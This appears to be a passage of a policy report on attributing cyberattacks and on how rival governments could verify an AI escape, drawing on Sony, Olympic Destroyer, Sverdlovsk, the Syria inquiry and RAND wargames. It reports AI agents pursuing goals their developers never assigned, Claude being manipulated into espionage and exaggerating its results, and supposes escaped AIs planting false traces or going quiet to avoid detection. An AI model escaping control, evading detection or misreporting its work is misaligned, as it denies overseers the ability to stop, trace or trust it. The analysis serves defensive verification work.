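| Microsoft Exchange: break-ins to email servers | 2 Mar 2021 | 19 July 2021 | 139 | United States and Britain, with other allies | China |
| Viasat: satellite modems disabled as Russia invaded Ukraine | 24 Feb 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 | European Union, Britain, United States and others | Russia |
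| Bybit: theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency | 21 Feb 2025 | 26 Feb 2025 | 5 | United States | North Korea, which denies such thefts in general |

The United States made the two quickest accusations alone, while the joint ones took at least 75 days. Egloff and Smeets explain that a coordinated accusation needs a lot of diplomatic preparation, although some groups, such as the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), have shortened it. Each government has to see enough evidence to join the accusation, and then agree on the wording. Joint accusations benefit smaller countries most, because they have more influence when they act with others.

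Governments that make an announcement together may still not agree. In July 2021 the United States blamed the Microsoft Exchange hacking on people affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, and NATO acknowledged its members' statements.

The time governments take to formally accuse an attacker is a poor guide to how fast they can identify one. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days, but Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces at the time, so other governments had reason to want their own evidence. American agencies called the SolarWinds intrusion "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January 2021, 23 days after it became known and 100 days before the formal accusation. Governments also usually lost little by spending a few more months on the evidence, because most of the damage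 had already happened. After an AI escape, such a delay would do great harm, and a hedged early statement like the one on SolarWinds might be the best they could do.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

In the Sony case, the US government quickly accused North Korea but kept its best evidence secret. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace had broken into the studio's network, disabled thousands of computers, released embarrassing emails and then threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. Stumme (2014), in *US accuses North Korea of Sony hack*, reported that Sony cancelled the film's Christmas Day release and that a North Korean envoy again denied involvement.

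The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack after 25 days. Its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, gave three grounds. The malware that erased Sony's data shared code, encryption methods and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses written into it had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

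Many security specialists were unimpressed by the FBI's statement linking North Korea to the Sony hack. Rob Graham of Errata Security said in The Christian Science Monitor's *FBI report light on evidence linking North Korea to Sony hack* that it mostly repeated what was already public. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, quoted in TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack*, pointed out that if the United States knew the signs of a North Korean attack, another country might know and imitate them.

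Others offered rival explanations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014), the security firm Norse had nine analysts on the case and suspected an employee who had left the studio in May. The malware contained the names of Sony's servers and some passwords, which suggested inside knowledge. Another firm, Taia Global, studied 20 unusual phrases in the hackers' messages and found that 15 matched Russian and nine Korean. Security consultant Ralph Echemendia noticed that the hackers hadn't mentioned *The Interview* until the press suggested it as their motive.

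These theories could not all be true, and each rested on thin evidence. Norse conceded that its findings were inconclusive. An intruder already inside Sony's network could have collected the server names and passwords there. The sceptics had a stronger argument that the public evidence didn't settle the question. Schneier's *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?* listed five possibilities and compared the FBI's position with the American government's claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. But Schneier also doubted that officials would accuse a country so formally unless they believed the accusation.

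Schneier also considered who gained from the accusation. Allan Friedman of George Washington University told him that it made diplomatic sense for the United States to sound overconfident, because other countries would then expect to be caught. Sony might have found it easier to defend itself against lawsuits if a foreign power was responsible.

In January 2015 the *New York Times* reported on intelligence the FBI might have been holding back. According to SecurityWeek's account of the report, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had got into North Korean networks in 2010 through China and Malaysia. According to Benton's *NSA Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say*, the evidence it gathered there was critical in persuading President Obama that North Korea was behind the Sony attack. The officials who described the operation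 were anonymous, so sceptics still had to take their word for it. Marc Rogers, a security researcher at CloudFlare, argued in Nextgov's *The FBI, North Korea and the future of cyber investigations* (2015) that if the FBI had used such intelligence, it should say so. But confirming the story would have given North Korea reason to search its machines.

Evidence that outsiders could examine came more slowly. In February 2016 a group of security companies led by Novetta published a comparison of the Sony malware with years of earlier attacks, and concluded that one established group had written it. This was strong evidence against the theory that a disgruntled employee was responsible. On 6 September 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony hack, the WannaCry attack and the theft of $81 million from a bank in Bangladesh, as PBS NewsHour's *North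 Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported. The 179-page complaint linked the attacks through email accounts, internet addresses and shared code. North Korea replied that Park did not exist.

The FBI was very probably right, but it asked people to accept its conclusion almost four years before it published a detailed case. Allies could see some of the evidence privately, while none of it was available to the independent experts people turned to for an informed opinion about the Sony attack.

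### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

The FBI's comparison of code works only if nobody copied the code on purpose. Goldsmith's worry came true at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, malware wiped computers that the organisers relied on. The official website went down, the stadium lost its wi-fi, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

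Within days, security companies had found similarities to the work of hackers from several countries. Some code fragments resembled tools used by Chinese groups. The file-deleting code resembled the work of Lazarus, the North Korean group blamed for the Sony attack, and other features resembled NotPetya, which Britain and the United States were about to blame on Russia. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had a long record of attacking the South, although it had also sent athletes to the games.

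The strongest clue pointing to North Korea was a hidden block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program, recording which versions of the tools built it. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that this block exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. But the block recorded tools from the late 1990s, while the program depended on features that did not exist until years later. Somebody had copied the block from the Lazarus malware into the program. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

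Suppose, with invented figures, that this block appears in 60 of every 100 Lazarus attacks and, by coincidence, in one of every 1,000 attacks by others. Finding it would multiply the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 600. If others also plant it deliberately in one attack in 20, finding it would multiply the odds by only about 12. A better match would not help, because a forger can copy the block perfectly. Investigators need evidence that is hard to fake.

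Kaspersky had shown that the clue was false, but not who planted it. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the American security company FireEye, largely ignored the code and traced the servers behind booby-trapped documents that the attackers had sent before the attack. He found a web address that the FBI had linked to Russian attempts to hack American state election systems in 2016. On 19 October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic attack, NotPetya and other operations, and Britain accused Russia of disguising itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia, whose athletes had been competing under a neutral flag because of a doping scandal, denied the accusations.

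The forger needed only a sample of North Korean malware, which security companies routinely share. An escaped AI could get such samples too. It could also leave misleading traces unintentionally, by reusing a known group's code because it worked.

### How accused states reply, and what the UN asks of accusers

Accused governments nearly always deny responsibility, but in different ways. North Korea offered to help investigate the Sony attack. Sergei Naryshkin, head of the Russian foreign intelligence service that the United States blamed for SolarWinds, told the BBC that he was "flattered" by the accusation but denied it. China often calls the United States the worse offender. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, notes that Russia and China now make public attributions of their own. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people they described as NSA agents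 and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games.

Rupp argues that because states typically accuse their adversaries, they should explain their reasons. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a report that asks states to consider all relevant information about an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. It says that accusations against a state "should be substantiated", and that evidence that an attack came from a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state. The General Assembly endorsed the report, and a second group reaffirmed these points in 2021.

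These commitments are not binding, and they do not specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the information behind an accusation, and the American government takes the same view. An accused state can therefore complain that nobody has backed up the charge, while the accuser says it has done so privately to its allies.

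The text about territory would matter after an escape, since the AI might be running on rented servers in a country whose government knew nothing about it. An accuser that treated the servers' location as proof of state involvement would be ignoring a point that all the major powers have accepted.

There is little experimental evidence about how official accusations affect citizens' beliefs. In a 2024 study, Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked about 2,000 Americans to judge hypothetical cyberattacks in which the suspect and the certainty of the attribution varied. People were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but the effect depended on the suspect and the respondent's party. The study measured support for a response, and people might believe an accusation without supporting retaliation. Still, it suggests that governments lose some support for a response when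 they admit uncertainty, so officials may be tempted to sound surer than they are.

### An accusation from an AI company

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. It based these claims mainly on records that only it could see.

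Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that the attackers stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was testing defences for a security firm, and had split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes exaggerated, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

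Several researchers asked for more evidence. Anthropic had named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which other organisations could have used to check their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that refused other users' requests or gave them poor results. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected that Anthropic was frightening people so that freely available models would be regulated out of existence. Anthropic first reported that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

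The critics were making an ordinary request. In the Sony case, other companies had samples of the malware, so they could test part of the FBI's claim and eventually did. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for GTG-1002. Anthropic could use its logs to establish how much of the work Claude had done, but it published almost nothing to support the claim about China.

In 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face with no person directing them, which has made the first part of Anthropic's claim much easier to believe. But that attack has no bearing on whether GTG-1002 was Chinese. If Anthropic or another developer reports an escape, outsiders will again be able to judge whether the AI was capable of escaping long before they can check whether it did.

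### When the suspect is not a state

Investigators of an AI escape could use the technical methods largely unchanged, but the operational and strategic methods were designed for human organisations. Analysts ask which country had a motive, look for the officials who gave the order and listen to their telephone calls. An AI acting alone would have no ministry, office or superiors to investigate. The NSA's evidence about the Sony attack came from watching the suspects' own computers, and there would be no such computers to watch if an AI had acted alone.

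Intelligence agencies could use the same access to rule out suspects. If their sources inside Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking units showed that those units were as puzzled as everybody else, a state operation would become less likely. This would be weaker evidence than an intercepted order, because it would have to cover every group capable of the attack. It would also be harder to publish, because a government would be revealing that it had broken into the networks of countries that had not carried out the attack.

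Analysts might consider only the usual suspects. Rid and Buchanan warn that prejudice can shape an investigation, and imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume without proof that Iran was behind them. An agency with a hundred Russia specialists will tend to attribute attacks to Russians.

Some reasons for publicly accusing an attacker would not apply to an escaped AI. Egloff and Smeets include deterrence and setting rules among the goals of public attribution, but an escaped AI can't be embarrassed or threatened with sanctions. Even with human hackers the deterrent effect is doubtful. A Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, cited by Egloff and Smeets, found that exposure made them pause but did not deter them. A Chinese army unit exposed by a report in February 2013 stopped the activity described there for 41 days, and did not return to its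 normal level until nearly 160 days after exposure. An AI that went quiet for 41 days would be harder to find, and some governments would conclude that the danger had passed.

Exposing an escaped AI would still help potential victims protect themselves. In 2020 Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said her agency had named Russian military intelligence as exploiting a particular software flaw because administrators fix a flaw sooner when they know a state is using it. A warning about an escaped AI could have the same effect if administrators believed it.

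The biggest advantage of a suspect that isn't a state is that fewer countries would have a reason to reject the evidence. In each row of the table, a government had its own conduct to deny. An AI acting alone has no government behind it, and so no allies who would have to choose between the evidence and their loyalty. The developer's home country would still have something to lose, as would any country whose hackers were the leading alternative explanation.

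A country hosting copies of an escaped AI would be in an easier position than one accused of a cyberattack. Jason Healey's ten-degree scale of state responsibility, which Egloff and Smeets reproduce, runs from a government that carries out the attack itself to one that forbids the attack and helps to stop it. A government that found copies in its data centres could admit this and put itself at the innocent end by cooperating. But under the 2015 UN report, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. A government that had known about the copies for weeks and done nothing would again have a reason to deny its own conduct.

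## What allows rival governments to accept the same evidence?

Britain and Australia could join American accusations of hacking because they had trusted the United States for decades and it showed them its evidence in private. China has no such history of trusting the United States, which would be just as wary of a Chinese report that a model had escaped. Rival governments have still sometimes accepted the same facts, usually when each could check the evidence without relying on the accuser or the accused.

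### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing. On Monday morning a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. The staff suspected their own reactors but found no leak, and other monitoring stations in the region also recorded raised radiation levels. Scientists could tell from the mix of radioactive elements that the source was a reactor and not a bomb, and weather records showed that the air had crossed the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but the Soviet news agency announced one that evening.

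Moscow could do nothing about the radioactive particles from Chernobyl once they had crossed the Soviet border in 1986, and any country downwind could take its own readings instead of relying on Sweden's. But other countries could not tell from the fallout why the reactor had exploded. The Soviet Union controlled the records and access to the surviving operators, and at a meeting in Vienna that August its delegation put most of the blame on the operators. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not revise this account until 1992, when they gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design.

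The same government had hidden an earlier accident for 13 years. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and a country with a complaint could only take it to the United Nations Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The spores killed livestock up to about 50 kilometres away but never reached another country. Some independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible.

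In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson's team could then visit the city and ask families where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had spent the daytime in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Villages further along the same line had lost sheep and cows. Airport records showed that the wind had blown that way on 2 April, and two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. This evidence could convince almost anybody, but only people inside the Soviet Union could have collected it while the government denied responsibility.

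An escaped AI could leave both sorts of evidence. Copies on servers in several countries would be like the fallout, since each government could examine the machines on its own territory. One company would probably hold all the records of how the AI got out, just as the Soviet authorities held the hospital files from Sverdlovsk.

### Listening for nuclear tests

Governments can also set up ways to collect evidence before they need it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, some detect sound in the oceans or the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. They transmit to a data centre in Vienna, which gives member states the raw recordings as well as its own analysis, so a government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna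 can have its own experts study the recordings.

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake slides two masses of rock past each other and produces stronger surface waves for an event of the same size. Seismologists can therefore usually tell them apart, but they cannot always distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a large conventional one. Radioactive gas shows that an explosion was nuclear. On 9 October 2006, seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test within minutes. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected small amounts of radioactive xenon, which analysts traced to North Korea using weather models.

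Open data can also clear an innocent country. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside government used recordings from several countries to place the event under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and concluded that it was probably an earthquake. By November a panel advising the CIA had also concluded that it was not a nuclear test. A similar network for AI could be just as useful when a company's ordinary outage sets off rumours of an escape.

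The host country operates each monitoring station and can switch it off. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. But other governments noticed straight away, and Russia could not switch off stations in other countries.

None of this has stopped a determined government from testing. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017, despite Security Council sanctions that China and Russia voted for, and the network recorded all five. The test ban treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not.

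### The Syria inquiry

In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create an inquiry to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. The United Nations ran it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2016 the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one attack with mustard gas.

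The hardest case was the attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, where the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. Syria had surrendered its declared chemical weapons after joining the OPCW in 2013, and inspectors had kept samples of a main ingredient of its sarin. Laboratories found the same distinctive impurities in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. On 26 October 2017 the inquiry reported that it was confident the Syrian government was responsible.

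Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited the town and could not vouch for everybody who had handled the samples. These were real weaknesses, although samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin. But Russia had already vetoed an extension of the inquiry on 24 October, two days before the report came out. It vetoed two more proposals to extend it on 16 and 17 November, and the inquiry ended.

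Supporters of the inquiry then bypassed the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2020 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017. The evidence improved, but Russia did not change its position. Russia and the United States had cooperated only when they did not have to agree about blame. In 2013 they arranged the removal of Syria's chemical weapons even though the United States blamed the Syrian government for that year's sarin attack near Damascus and Russia blamed the rebels.

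### What exists for AI

By late November 2026 governments and companies had four arrangements that could carry evidence of an escape.

| Arrangement | What it may see | Whom it tells | Do rivals trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Whatever the sender includes in a warning | The other government | Only as far as they trust the sender |
| UN scientific panel | Mainly published research and reports | All UN members and the public | China voted for its members, the United States against |
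| Network of national AI institutes | Models that developers let its members test | Developers and member governments, sometimes the public | Mostly among American allies |
| Evaluators inside companies | What the company shows them | The company first, then the public on agreed terms | Beijing has little reason to trust Americans inspecting an American company |

A channel between the American and Chinese governments would serve this purpose most directly, but it has a difficult history. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls on computer chips. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser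 at the time, said that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In May 2026, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of a channel.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent kept chip controls out of the proposal. Five days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "SI".

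Bessent wants a channel through which each side can promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Unlike the fallout, a bare warning would give the recipient only the sender's word. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could assure the other that agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The channel would be much more useful if each warning included something the recipient could look for on its own territory, such as the fingerprint of the model's file or the internet addresses the model had used.

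Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anybody would check compliance.

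The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that officials were preparing it as part of their trade talks, so a trade dispute could halt it. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Such talks have stopped before. Talks on avoiding accidents between the two countries' ships and aircraft stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

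The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reaches far more governments. Its preliminary report in July was meant to give every member state the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays the panel's warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to act. In February, China and most American allies voted in the General Assembly to approve the panel's 40 members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

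On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes its finding that the agents collectively pursued a goal their developers had not assigned. The brief came out 26 days after the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, and its figures for agents and messages, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, match theirs. A government that distrusted OpenAI's logs would gain no second source from the panel, but it might learn that scientists from its own region had read the evidence and found it credible.

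National AI institutes come closer to doing their own tests. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched a network in November 2024. Members have run the same tests on the same models and compared their results, which would help prepare them to examine a captured copy together. But they mostly depend on developers to give them access voluntarily. China was not a founding member, though it has its own body for contact with foreign institutes.

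Evaluators inside companies get the deepest access, because they can read what agents were thinking. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack showed how much evaluators with this access can find, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove material from their report. A foreign government would have to trust both the company and the evaluators it let in.

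### What would count as an escape?

China seems willing to discuss definitions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people on the Chinese negotiating side. It proposes that China and the United States first agree which model behaviours count as severe loss of control, then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. It mentions models escaping as well as models out of control.

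The incidents covered by the planned US-China channel will depend on what triggers its use. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's. An escaped AI that paid for its servers and left other people's systems alone would meet neither.

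The UN panel's definition covers such an AI because nobody could stop it. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* calls the definition a practical threshold. But the definition also covers breakouts, and two governments could argue for weeks over whether humans could "reliably" stop a system.

A definition based on observable events would be easier to apply. Governments could agree, for example, to call it an escape if a developer shut down every copy of a model it controlled, in front of foreign witnesses, and copies elsewhere kept running. The witnesses would not have to settle whether the AI had escaped on its own or been stolen. But the developer would have to cut off its paying customers, and might refuse if the evidence were still weak. It could also have forgotten about some of its own copies, as OpenAI found in July.

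### Testing a captured copy

If police seized a machine that was running a suspected escaped AI, rival governments would want to know that nobody had tampered with the machine and that the model on it really was the AI in question. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has rules for a similar problem with chemical samples. Its inspectors seal samples on site, divide them and send them to at least two approved laboratories, along with control samples that the laboratories can't tell apart from the real ones. The inspected country also gets a portion.

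After an escape, officials from several countries could watch technicians copy the contents of the seized machine and calculate a digital fingerprint of the copy. Each official would keep the fingerprint, which would expose any later tampering with the copy. Laboratories in different countries could then test the model, mixed in with unrelated models as controls, on computers with no outside connection.

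Rival governments would also need something to compare the evidence with. In Syria, inspectors could make this comparison because they had obtained a sample of the government's chemical weapons ingredients three years before the attack. AI developers could deposit a fingerprint of every finished model with several governments, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. After an escape, a developer could not pass off another file as the original.

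If somebody had compressed the escaped copy, its fingerprint would no longer match the original's, and the laboratories would have to compare the copy's answers with the original's. Each side could seal its answers before seeing the other's. Suppose, with invented figures, that two unrelated models give the same one-word answer to 60 per cent of an agreed set of questions, while a compressed copy agrees with its original on 95 per cent. On 300 questions, an unrelated model would match the original on about 180 answers and almost never on more than 210, while the copy would match on about 285.

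However, models from different developers can resemble each other if one was trained on the other's outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese start-ups used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. A model trained on those conversations might answer much as Claude does. If it escaped, investigators who compared models carelessly would blame Anthropic, so the controls would have to include known imitators.

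### Who would investigate?

Altman suggested in 2024 that advanced AI might need something like the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to it as a model. Goldstein thinks Washington is years away from any consensus on AI security and that the obstacles to monitoring and verification may be insurmountable. He wants the leading companies to move first, with shared reporting requirements, common testing protocols and a jointly funded research centre. That could work quickly among American companies that already compete under the same laws, but it would do little to persuade Beijing, which would see American companies vouching for one another.

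In September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain thresholds. But Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A narrower agreement that covered only the investigation of suspected escapes would require less of him, and he has already accepted the channel.

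The Syria inquiry had a temporary mandate, so an ally of the accused could end the inquiry by refusing to extend it. Under such an agreement, a permanent team that any member could call in would be harder to stop, and members could approve its staff and laboratories before anyone knew whose model would escape. Singapore, which belongs to the institutes' network and has close ties with both the United States and China, might supply investigators whom both could tolerate. The accused government could still keep them out of its data centres, as Moscow could have kept Meselson out of Sverdlovsk, so the team would do best to examine copies of the model that had reached other countries.

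### What sharing would give away

Any government or company asked to share evidence would worry about what else it was handing over. A copy of a leading model is worth billions of dollars and might be dangerous, so giving it to a rival's laboratory could make the emergency worse. A neutral laboratory could hold the copy and let others send questions to the model. The sealed comparison would reveal only 300 words of answers, which is trivial compared with 16 million conversations. Transcripts are more sensitive because they can reveal how a company trains its agents, but some questions, such as whether the AI planned its own escape, could not be answered without them.

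Nuclear weapons inspectors similarly need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without seeing its design, which no government will show a rival. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed firing neutrons through a warhead into detectors that its owner has secretly preset. The presets are chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake produces uneven totals. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the warhead in question and which to use on one known to be genuine, so an owner who rigged a set to suit a fake would risk exposure. Nobody has a comparable method for reading an AI's transcripts without learning its developer's secrets.

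Evidence about how an AI got out might also show hackers how to get in. After the Hugging Face attack, the companies involved could wait to publish the flaws until engineers had repaired them. During an escape, the flaws the AI used might still be open at thousands of companies, and a government that sent Beijing or Washington a full account would be giving a rival's hackers a working method. Investigators could first share fingerprints and addresses, which help others find copies of the AI without explaining the break-in, and hold back the rest until the repairs were done. The fingerprints and addresses would be enough to establish that the AI existed, but perhaps not how dangerous it was.

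Intelligence is the hardest evidence to share, because an agency can lose its source through a single disclosure. The nuclear test network eases this problem, because a government whose secret satellites or sensors have detected a test can cite the public recordings without revealing its own. No such network exists for AI, so a government that learned of an escape by spying on a foreign company would have to expose its access or stay vague about its evidence, as the FBI did after the Sony hack.

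Governments sometimes decide that disclosing secret intelligence is worth the risk. In 1992 IAEA laboratories analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of sites where the country seemed to be hiding nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency showed them to its governing board in a closed session. The photographs and laboratory results came from different sources but supported each other, and the board demanded access to the sites. Less than three weeks later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty that required it to admit inspectors.

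## Can governments act before they agree?

The IAEA's governors had laboratory results and satellite photographs when they accepted the case against North Korea. After an AI escape, governments might have to choose a response before they had evidence that strong. RAND, an American research organisation, has put officials in roughly that position in a series of exercises.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

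*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

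The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. A week later in the game, a briefer tells them that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

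Before the briefing, the players in every run argued about who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

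Suppose, with invented figures, that an official sees a 40 per cent chance that China was responsible for an attack, a 30 per cent chance that terrorists were, and a 30 per cent chance that an escaped AI was. Mobilising against China is more likely to be right than either of the other responses, but it still has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. If an AI was responsible, mobilising would also antagonise the government whose help the United States most needs. Calling Beijing to propose a joint lockdown would reveal what American investigators know, which would be a mistake if China was the attacker.

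The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, but Beijing might see little difference between those measures and mobilisation.

### Measures that suit any culprit

The players looked for measures that would be right whoever was to blame, which they called "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the example above, isolating an infected data centre would help in all three cases, so the official would not need to decide which one applied.

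Carrying out these measures would be harder than agreeing on them. Players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down networked machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the machines might be imported, so officials would need help from foreign manufacturers. Some players wanted off switches built into the hardware, in case a compromised machine did not respond to a remote command. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

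"No-regret" is also too strong a term. The scenario made clear that there had been an attack, so the players' list accounts for whoever or whatever the attacker might be, but not for the possibility that there was no attack. If officials had isolated data centres during the outages of November 2026, which were caused by a router and a software bug, they would have made the disruption worse.

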